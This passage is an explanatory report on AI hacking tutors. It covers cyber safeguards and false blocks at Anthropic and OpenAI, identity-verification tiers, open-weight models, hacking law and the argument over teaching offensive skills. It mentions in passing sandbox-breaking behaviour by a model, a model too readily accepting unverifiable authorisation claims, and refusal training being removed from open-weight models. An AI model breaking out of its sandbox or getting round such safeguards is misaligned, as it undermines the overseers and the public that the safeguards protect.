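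The switching can still be confusing. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files and search results, so a student can trigger a block by uploading the exercise's files with an innocent question. The conversation then stays on Opus until the student switches back, which may trigger another block because the original request is still in the conversation.

Anthropic charges for some requests that are blocked before the model starts to answer, but only in biology, AI development and attempts to copy the model's reasoning, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. Cyber requests are exempt from this charge, which suggests that Anthropic is less confident that those blocks are correct.

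### What changed with Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). At that rate, a student who used to hit ten blocks a month might now hit four.

Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both claims can be true if the new classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because the company would then need a smaller safety margin. But the 60% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

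The change also seems to help learners less than it helps defenders, because Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing. If the reduction came mainly from requests near the boundary, students may get more help finding a mistake in practice code but no more help exploiting it.

### Proving who you are

Customers who need more than the public model offers can apply to have some safeguards relaxed. The conditions are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

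| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

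Individual applicants need a paid plan and government photo identification, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. It aims to decide on their applications within two days. It normally keeps data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse. It warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

Access widened greatly during 2026. In April, only about 40 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By December, individuals with a passport and a subscription could apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work.

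Anthropic's examples of individuals the programme is for are independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. Students aren't listed, though some do this work and could apply on that basis. A student who mainly wants help with CTF exercises fits none of the descriptions and would get only the defensive tier, which doesn't list exploit writing.

Universities can apply as organisations, but the higher tiers are a poor fit for a class. Red Team Access is for teams whose core work is offensive security. It requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls, and it allows at most 75 users, while the Arizona State course had 720 students. A small team that tests the university's own network would have a better chance of getting access.

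An organisation can support its Red Team application by showing that its testers hold certifications such as OSCP, whose exam requires candidates to break into practice machines. Someone training for that exam therefore has to practise without the access that the certificate would later help them get. This shows that the programme is for people who are already qualified, but it isn't a serious barrier, because people earned OSCP for years without AI.

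### What this means for a training platform

A company that wants to offer a Claude-based hacking tutor with relaxed safeguards has no way to get one approved as of December 2026. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only an organisation's internal work. Serving customers requires a separate approval for each service or product, and the rules depend on how close the customer gets to the model:

- In a managed service, the company's staff use Claude and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
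- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for these in the lowest tier.
- In an unconstrained product, customers can prompt the model themselves. Applications aren't open yet.

A tutor is almost by definition an unconstrained product, since students ask it questions and read its replies. A company that added one to an account approved for internal use would break the programme's terms and could lose its access.

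A system like EDUHints, in which an instructor reviews every hint, comes closer to a managed service, but a student's question would probably still reach the model, so the system might not qualify. Anthropic lets customers of some outside platforms apply individually through an enrolment link from the platform. A training company might be able to use that arrangement, but each learner would have to pass the checks separately.

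A platform can still build a tutor on the ordinary public models, but the tutor would have those models' safeguards. It could explain a type of security flaw much more reliably than it could help a student exploit one. The platform knows that its practice machines exist to be attacked, which is better evidence of permission to attack them than a photo ID. But it currently has no approved way to use that evidence to relax Claude's safeguards.

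### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI has been more explicit about education. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published in May 2026, lists security education among the work that approved customers can continue with fewer interruptions.

In one of the post's examples, which is close to what students do, a user asks for a demonstration exploit for a publicly known flaw. The default GPT-5.5 declines and offers defensive help, such as a tool that checks whether software is out of date. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. Only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber runs the attack against a live website.

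The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Individuals can apply only for Blue. What they get depends on the model, according to the programme's current help page from OpenAI:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
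| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

An individual learner can therefore get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the strongest models. In September OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities to Blue after an initial trial, and it was still working on this when it last updated its help pages. OpenAI launched the most specialised model in November with *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This model is for finding and confirming exploitable flaws within limits the researcher sets.

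The help page doesn't mention education. It limits Daybreak to authorised defensive work on systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. A practice machine meets the permission condition, but whether solving a CTF exercise counts as "defensive" is open to interpretation. The May post suggests it can, since OpenAI included education then and doesn't seem to have withdrawn it.

Applicants must be at least 18, which excludes most of the teenagers who enter school hacking contests. Daybreak also isn't available in every region. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. These requirements are reasonable precautions against stolen accounts, which attackers have used to reach AI models, but they add cost and effort for a beginner who only wants help with homework.

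Training platforms face much the same obstacle at OpenAI as at Anthropic. OpenAI forbids customers from using Daybreak in anything that serves outside users, and directs them to a separate partner programme. SENSAI, pwn.college's tutor, runs on GPT-5.6 and is open to the public, so its students probably get the standard safeguards unless pwn.college has a special arrangement.

OpenAI also adjusts its safeguards to the user. GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, and users under 18 get age-based limits. A student who spends a semester asking how to break into computer systems might look riskier than the average customer. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcements what makes an account high-risk, so it is hard to know how often students face these extra refusals.

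Google's general rules leave more to the company's discretion. The December 2024 version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans using its models to produce malware or compromise other people's services, but allows Google to make exceptions for educational purposes. Students can't rely on an exception because Google doesn't have to make one. The policy also doesn't determine what Gemini's filters block.

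### Complaints about false blocks

Security professionals complained about Fable 5 almost immediately. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but put the share of sessions affected at under 5% on average. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a large security training organisation, told the security magazine CSO that Fable 5 had handed his routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, to the weaker model. Anthropic later listed both as benign or closely related to benign uses.

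Lee's experience is consistent with Anthropic's figure, because most people never ask Claude about security. If 3% of all sessions concerned security and the safeguards interrupted every one, the average would still be under 5%. An average over all customers is therefore a poor guide to what a security student should expect. Anthropic's help page is more useful. There, the company tells people doing even routine security work on Fable to expect a high rate of switches to the weaker model.

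*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully test Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

The most precise evidence of false blocks comes from Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, points out that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with security. Students do most of their hacking exercises in a terminal, so a classifier that wrongly flags ordinary terminal work will probably flag theirs more often.

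Anthropic has responded mainly by making the classifiers more precise, and the drop in blocks with Fable 5.2 suggests this is working. The company also asks users to report blocks that seem wrong.

OpenAI has had similar problems for longer. Its *Cyber Safety*, written for GPT-5.3-Codex earlier in 2026, describes sending suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2 and warns that this could affect legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI then hoped that very few users would need trusted access. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and acknowledged that they could stop legitimate defensive work.

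Joining a verification programme doesn't end these difficulties. In August a user complained in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, about losing Daybreak Blue after more than a month. OpenAI's support staff had confirmed a technical fault, but when the user verified again, the system marked the user ineligible and the staff couldn't change the result. Another user reported the same problem. OpenAI has since apologised on its troubleshooting page for the error, but it doesn't promise to restore access to everyone affected.

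These complaints show that false blocks happen, but not how common they are for learners, because people who get a normal answer have no reason to write about it. RAND's trial gives a rough idea for people attempting practice attacks. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, but the trial used 2025 models with different safeguards. Neither company seems to have published a false-block rate for students.

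### Why companies don't just trust the user

Both companies could avoid many false blocks by letting users explain that they are on a course, but attackers can give the same explanation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. That would help criminals as much as honest students, which is a good reason to add a classifier and an identity check rather than rely on the model's judgement.

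CTF exercises are particularly hard to set rules for because companies also use them to measure how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) cites a rise in CTF scores from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November as a sign of growing cyber ability. A company that treats solving these exercises as evidence of a dangerous skill in its safety tests can hardly treat it as plainly harmless when a customer asks for it. The classifier mostly detects the skill, which transfers to real systems even though the exercises are harmless.

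### Open-weight models

None of these rules binds someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Anthropic and OpenAI can enforce their rules because every request passes through their systems. They can run a classifier on each request, check a customer's passport and close an account. Someone who downloads a model has no account to close, and no classifier runs unless they install one.

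The developer of an open-weight model can still train it to refuse dangerous requests and can attach conditions to its licence. But users can undo that training, and the developer has no practical way to tell when someone breaks the conditions. Someone who rents a computer to run the model, or uses a hosted copy, may have to accept the hosting company's rules, which can be looser than a major AI developer's or barely enforced.

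Blocks by Anthropic and OpenAI therefore restrict a determined user only as far as the companies' models outperform downloadable ones. That advantage has disappeared for beginners' exercises but remains for the hardest attacks, where Anthropic concentrates Fable's safeguards.

Honest learners can use open-weight models as well. A university could run one for its tutor, avoid the false blocks and keep students' questions on its own servers. It would then have to take over the AI company's work, including deciding what the tutor may answer and watching for students with a real target. An instructor who removes the model's refusals so that it will help with coursework also removes them for everyone else who can use the tutor.

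### What the law says about helping

The law still applies to people who use open-weight models, and it can also apply to those who help them. Neither Britain nor the United States bans learning to hack, and in both countries a helper's liability depends mostly on what the helper knew or intended.

In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply an "article" intending someone to use it for computer misuse, or believing that this is likely. The term includes any program or electronic data, so it could arguably cover a file of written instructions as well as a hacking tool. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Serious Crime Act 2007 also makes it an offence to encourage or assist a crime, which can include teaching someone how to commit one.

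The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has no general offence of supplying hacking tools, but it does ban trafficking in passwords and similar information with intent to defraud. Prosecutors can also charge someone with conspiracy or aiding and abetting for helping a hacker, but they must prove that the person meant to help the crime happen.

A teacher who gives a class ordinary security tools and practice machines is therefore fairly safe legally in both countries, but not if a student mentions a plan to break into a former employer's network and the teacher keeps helping. It is less clear how these laws would apply to help from an AI model, because they depend on a person's belief or intent, and the company that runs the model may never have read the conversation.

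## Does teaching hacking with AI do more good than harm?

Teaching hacking with AI probably does more good than harm when the tutor sticks to practice exercises. That judgement rests on arguments and rough estimates, because nobody has counted how many attackers or defenders a tutor produces. Universities argued over whether to teach hacking long before AI tutors existed, and their experience is some of the best evidence available.

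### The fight over virus-writing classes

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write computer viruses. Graham Cluley of the anti-virus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that everybody in the field thought it "an appalling idea". He said none of his staff who had stopped malicious code had ever needed to write a new virus. According to eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy*, two groups of anti-virus professionals argued that students could learn enough from safe programs that can't reproduce but show how an infection gets in.

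George Ledin, who taught a similar class at Sonoma State University, defended the idea in Communications of the ACM in 2011. He argued that people can't protect themselves from what they don't know, and that the taboo on dissecting corpses had held back medicine for centuries. He answered the charge that such courses would produce hordes of malicious hackers by pointing out that doctors and pharmacists also know how to kill, and society still benefits from training them.

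The outbreaks that critics feared don't seem to have happened. Ford and Allen (2008), in *Malware teaching considered harmful?*, opposed having students write malware but knew of no immediate damage from Calgary's classes. Schneier (2007), in *Teaching Viruses and Worms*, reported that no new malware had escaped from Ledin's course. However, he wrote only weeks after the spring semester and added that nobody had written a virus for a class project. A crime committed years later would also be hard to trace to a course.

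According to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*, opinion had softened by 2005, when Calgary added a course on writing spam and spyware. The head of one security company preferred to hire engineers who already knew how spam worked.

The debate over teaching students to write viruses applies only partly to AI hacking tutors. A virus can spread by itself, so a careless student could cause damage by accident. An attack written for one practice machine usually doesn't spread, so the main worry with AI tutors is deliberate misuse.

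### The case for

Supporters argue that defenders need attackers' skills, and an experiment by Mink and Greifeneder provides some evidence for this. They taught one group of students using attacks and another using defensive methods, and the first group's test results suggested a better understanding of security (summarised in Alashwali, 2014, *Incorporating Hacking Projects in Computer and Information Security Education*).

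Ford and Allen counter that students need to understand viruses to defend against them, but can learn this without writing one. Their own course at the Florida Institute of Technology banned writing malware and used harmless programs to demonstrate the same mechanisms, and they reported good exam results. This objection is strong against virus-writing classes but weaker against CTF exercises, which are already fairly harmless demonstrations. Penetration testers also break into systems for a living, so they need to practise doing it.

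An AI tutor could also help because human mentors are scarce, as the Arizona State researchers found. But no study has shown that students learn more hacking with an AI tutor, and a mentor does more than answer questions. In Times Higher Education's *Should I be worried about where my cybersecurity students will end*, a lecturer says a few students each semester ask how to hack a lover's phone, and others attend the classes on attack but never the ones on defence. A teacher can notice this and talk to the student. An AI tutor may refuse to help hack a phone, but nobody will know the student asked unless someone reads the conversation. That is a good reason to use AI tutors alongside teachers rather than in place of them.

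Most learners are probably legitimate, but the evidence is limited. Alashwali surveyed 39 students at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia after a hacking project. Thirty disagreed that they might use their new skills to cause damage or loss, four were neutral and five agreed. With so few students, the true share who would agree could plausibly be between about 4% and 27%. The students were all women, and most said religion would hold them back, so the result may not apply elsewhere. Agreeing with the statement also doesn't mean that a student is planning a crime.

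In *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education* (2023), Hynninen found that claims about hacking courses turning students into criminals were mostly anecdotal. He analysed 110 students' reflections on a course he taught in Finland, where 82 students described defensive skills or knowledge, 54 described offensive ones, and some described both. But the students were writing for their teacher and could count the work towards the course, so they had little reason to mention any bad intentions.

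Studies of what students did are less reassuring. In *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011), students learned two kinds of network attack in an isolated laboratory. Each time they practised, their laptops sent considerably more malicious packets (small units of data) over the university's ordinary network. In a later study by Trabelsi and Ibrahim, cited by Alashwali, about 85% of students said they had tried an attack outside the lab.

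Most of these students presumably acted out of curiosity rather than criminal intent, and some may have tested their own equipment. Still, the results show that a legitimate student can misuse a skill within days of learning it.

### Isn't it all public already?

Supporters also argue that hacking knowledge is already public. On this view, a tutor does harm only if it gives malicious people help they couldn't get elsewhere. Hynninen quotes a version of this argument from Radziwill and colleagues, who point out that hackers will exist whether or not universities teach hacking.

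The argument makes the right comparison, but it can be used to support too strong a conclusion. Libraries and websites have explained common attacks for decades, and many beginners still got stuck and quit. A tutor is meant to get people past that point. If it added nothing to the public material, it wouldn't help honest students either, so supporters can't claim both that it teaches well and that it makes no difference to an attacker.

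The argument is stronger because other AI systems are available. A malicious beginner who loses access to a tutor can still use a general chatbot or agents like those that Sperisen and colleagues tested. As long as these are easy to get, closing a tutor would prevent relatively little harm.

### The case against

Critics can argue that an AI tutor removes the frustration that stops many would-be attackers. Macaulay and colleagues welcome the newcomers whom AI has helped past such obstacles, but some of those newcomers could be malicious. Aguirre and colleagues advised AI companies not to enable new would-be attackers like these.

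The best evidence against this argument comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which examined data from the cybercrime underground and concluded that AI's role as a hacking instructor is "overstated". New recruits value the knowledge, but they value the friends, subculture and identity that come with learning to hack just as much, and a chatbot can't easily supply those. The study also found that AI wasn't widely lowering the skill needed to enter cybercrime, and that AI coding tools were mainly useful to people who were already skilled.

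That evidence comes from criminal communities, so it may miss people who learn alone with an AI and have less need to join one. The paper also came out in March 2026, before RAND published its results on agents. Even so, the evidence makes a wave of tutor-trained criminals look less likely.

Frustration is a poor safeguard. It stops people who lack patience, time or a helpful friend, whatever their intentions. An attacker who expects to make money may be more willing to persist than an honest student who is only curious.

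Another worry is that an AI tutor can teach thousands of people at once, while a professor can teach a few dozen. But a tutor with more users also reaches more honest learners, so scale worsens the balance of good and harm only if it raises the proportion of attackers. That could happen on a public platform, where anyone can open an account, whereas a university knows its enrolled students.

An AI tutor can't verify a student's intent, but neither can a professor or a textbook. In 2003 the University of Calgary promised to vet students for its virus-writing course, but vetting can't predict what a student will do with a skill years later.

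Kristiania's *Why we should not teach hacking to IT bachelor students* (2023) raises a different concern, that bachelor's students may lack the basic knowledge and maturity for the subject. Trabelsi's results fit this concern better than the fear that some students are secretly criminals. The concern supports teaching the basics first more than it supports never teaching hacking.

### Counting extra attackers

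These arguments fit into a simple formula:

extra capable attackers = learners × share with malicious intent × added chance of becoming capable

"Capable" could mean able to break into a poorly maintained real system. The added chance is how much more likely a malicious learner is to become capable with the tutor than with the other help they could get.

Suppose that 100,000 people use a tutor in a year, 0.5% of them are malicious, and the tutor raises their chance of becoming capable by 4 percentage points. That gives 500 malicious learners and 20 extra capable attackers. All the numbers in this table are invented:

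| Situation | Learners | Malicious share | Added chance | Extra attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100,000 | 0.5% | 4 points | 20 |
| Twice as many learners | 200,000 | 0.5% | 4 points | 40 |
| Only enrolled students | 100,000 | 0.1% | 4 points | 4 |
| Platform popular with criminals | 100,000 | 5% | 4 points | 200 |
| Good help available elsewhere | 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 |
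| Almost no help elsewhere | 100,000 | 0.5% | 20 points | 100 |

Only the number of learners is easy to measure, because a platform can count its users.

Nobody has measured what share of a tutor's users are malicious. Applying the rate from Alashwali's survey, five students out of 39, to the starting example would give more than 500 extra attackers, but it would count everyone who agreed with one survey statement as a committed criminal. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. It could improve these guesses, though it would include only people who had been caught.

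The closest measurement of the added chance comes from RAND's trial, in which AI raised novices' completion rate on the easiest attack chain by 18 percentage points, though this result was statistically uncertain. That figure is probably much too high for this formula, because the comparison group had no AI, while a malicious learner who lost access to a tutor would still have other AI. The trial also measured how well novices performed with AI's help rather than what they learned from it.

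The formula also treats intent as fixed. A new skill might tempt a student who had never thought of attacking anyone, while a good course might persuade another student to stay within the law. If a tutor changes what people want to do, the formula should not rely on the number of malicious learners at the start.

### Counting extra defenders

The benefit has the same form:

extra capable defenders = learners × share who go into defensive work × added chance of becoming capable

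If 20% of the 100,000 learners go into defensive work and the tutor again adds 4 points, it produces 800 extra defenders, or 40 for every extra attacker. The ratio is 20% divided by 0.5%, because the number of learners and the added chance are the same in both calculations and cancel out. It would stay the same if the number of learners doubled or the tutor's effect on everyone halved.

Other help therefore matters most when it helps attackers and defenders differently. An attacker can have an agent do the work, but a student who has an agent do an exercise may learn nothing. If agents reduce the tutor's added chance to 0.5 points for attackers but leave it at 4 for defenders, there are 320 extra defenders for each extra attacker.

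Counting people isn't enough, because one attacker may do far more damage than one defender prevents:

net benefit = extra defenders × harm each prevents − extra attackers × harm each causes

In the starting example, the tutor does more harm than good only if the average extra attacker causes over 40 times as much harm as the average extra defender prevents. That is possible, since the activist in Anthropic's report broke into at least 14 organisations, while a new defender might spend a year on routine repairs for one company. But a tester who finds a flaw in widely used software can protect thousands of organisations.

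The result also depends on whether graduates can find work. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* suggests that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may be economic, as layoffs and a weak job market push skilled developers into it. If only 2% of learners found defensive work and 1% were malicious, the starting example would give 80 defenders and 40 attackers. That two-to-one ratio would make the training much harder to justify. No study of tutors has measured either percentage.

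### How far can expert estimates help?

Researchers from SaferAI and other organisations attempted a much more detailed calculation in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* splits the yearly damage from an attack into the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. It covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable governments.

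For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the damage in a world where AI gave attackers negligible help. They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular hacking task. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed and revised their answers. A computer simulation repeatedly drew values from the ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for the total damage.

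The AI of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more, and no single factor explained the increases. The number of attackers grew noticeably for ransomware against small companies but hardly at all against large ones. This pattern is plausible if AI mostly helps newcomers attack easier targets.

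The estimates deserve little trust as forecasts. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the other eight scenarios by playing five different experts, and one human expert checked its numbers for implausible values.

On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts are therefore least reliable on quantities, and one of these, the number of attackers, is the factor that matters most in judging a tutor.

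The two scenarios in which AI reduced the damage also look doubtful. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, and this alone lowered the calculated average.

Human experts made odd estimates too. One apparently ignored the starting figure without AI and gave a value only a third as large. Nobody can yet check any of the estimates against real attacks. The four factors are also multiplied together, so an expert who overestimates each by 20% gets a total more than twice as high as it should be (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

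The model also leaves out defenders' responses and is based on the assumption that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Both choices raise the estimated damage. On the other hand, the model's "state of the art" AI completed 55% of the tasks on one hacking test and 12.5% on another, and AI systems have improved greatly since then.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree, which seems a fair use. The study models attackers who use AI, not people who learn from a tutor, so it can't settle whether tutors do more good than harm.

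### Which precautions are worth the cost?

A precaution can make a tutor less useful to attackers, stop some of them from using it, or change what students want to do. It can also drive away honest learners.

| Measure | Cost to learners | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the tutor to set exercises | No help with their own projects | Using the tutor against a real target | Skills used elsewhere later |
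| Isolated practice machines | Little, and they may help | Accidents and attacks that spread | Students repeating an attack at home |
| Logging conversations | Less privacy, and perhaps fewer basic questions | Open misuse, if someone reads the logs | Harmless-looking questions |
| Identity checks for advanced modules | Delay, and exclusion of some honest learners | Anonymous users and known offenders | Real students with bad intentions |
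| Teaching law and ethics | Course time | Careless or curious misuse | People who know the law and ignore it |

Limiting the tutor to set exercises is a sensible default. Students who want to discuss a wider project can ask a teacher, and a malicious user has to figure out more of how to apply a lesson to a real target without the tutor's help. But the limit only works while the model follows its instructions.

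Isolating the lab may not hinder learning. *Virtualization based ethical educational platform* describes a virtual laboratory for practising attacks that overload a system. Students practised more, completed more exercises and needed fewer training hours there than in physical laboratories. But Trabelsi's students also practised in an isolated lab, and they still sent malicious traffic elsewhere.

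*Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes how Calgary combined almost all of these measures. The laboratory had no outside network connection, and card readers and cameras recorded who was there. Students worked in pairs, and a computer wouldn't work until both partners had logged in, so neither could misuse it alone. Students also signed a legal agreement. Before entering the laboratory, they spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics.

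Most of this is hard to copy online, where a student usually works alone at home. The nearest substitute is logging conversations with the tutor. Logging can deter students who know that staff might read their conversations, but it does little if nobody reads them. It may also discourage beginners who use an AI tutor because they are embarrassed to ask a person. Staff could make this less likely by reviewing only flagged conversations and telling students what they look for.

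Identity checks have a clearer trade-off. Suppose a check drives away half of the malicious learners in the starting example and a tenth of the future defenders. It prevents 10 extra attackers but also 80 extra defenders, so it is worthwhile only if an attacker causes more than eight times as much harm as a defender prevents. That makes it a poor choice for a beginners' course on common web mistakes, but it could be worthwhile for an advanced module on attacking power grids, where an attacker could do far more damage and few beginners would lose out. AI companies already make a similar distinction in their verification programmes.

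Law and ethics lessons address the misuse that Trabelsi observed, by students who may not have realised they needed permission to experiment on the campus network, but it is less clear that the lessons work. Alashwali's students saw a presentation on Saudi cybercrime law and signed a pledge, and five still agreed that they might misuse their skills. When the students were asked what would stop them, 47% chose fear of the law, 82% chose ethics and 92% chose religion. A lesson about who gets hurt may therefore persuade more students than a list of penalties.

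In the last year of his study, Hynninen added questions about legal and illegal uses to each assignment, and thought the questions might have led students to write more about ethics. But students who write about ethics may still behave badly, and Aycock and Barker acknowledged that they hadn't measured whether their non-technical safeguards worked. A university could run a better test with Trabelsi's method by giving the ethics lesson to some classes before an attack exercise and to others afterwards, then comparing the malicious traffic from their laptops.

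In *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, Trabelsi, McCoey and Wang examined network logs and student surveys and found a potentially high risk that students would misuse what they learned. They still strongly recommend teaching attacks, provided that courses also teach ethics. Their support carries some weight because they had seen more direct evidence of misuse than most people in this debate.
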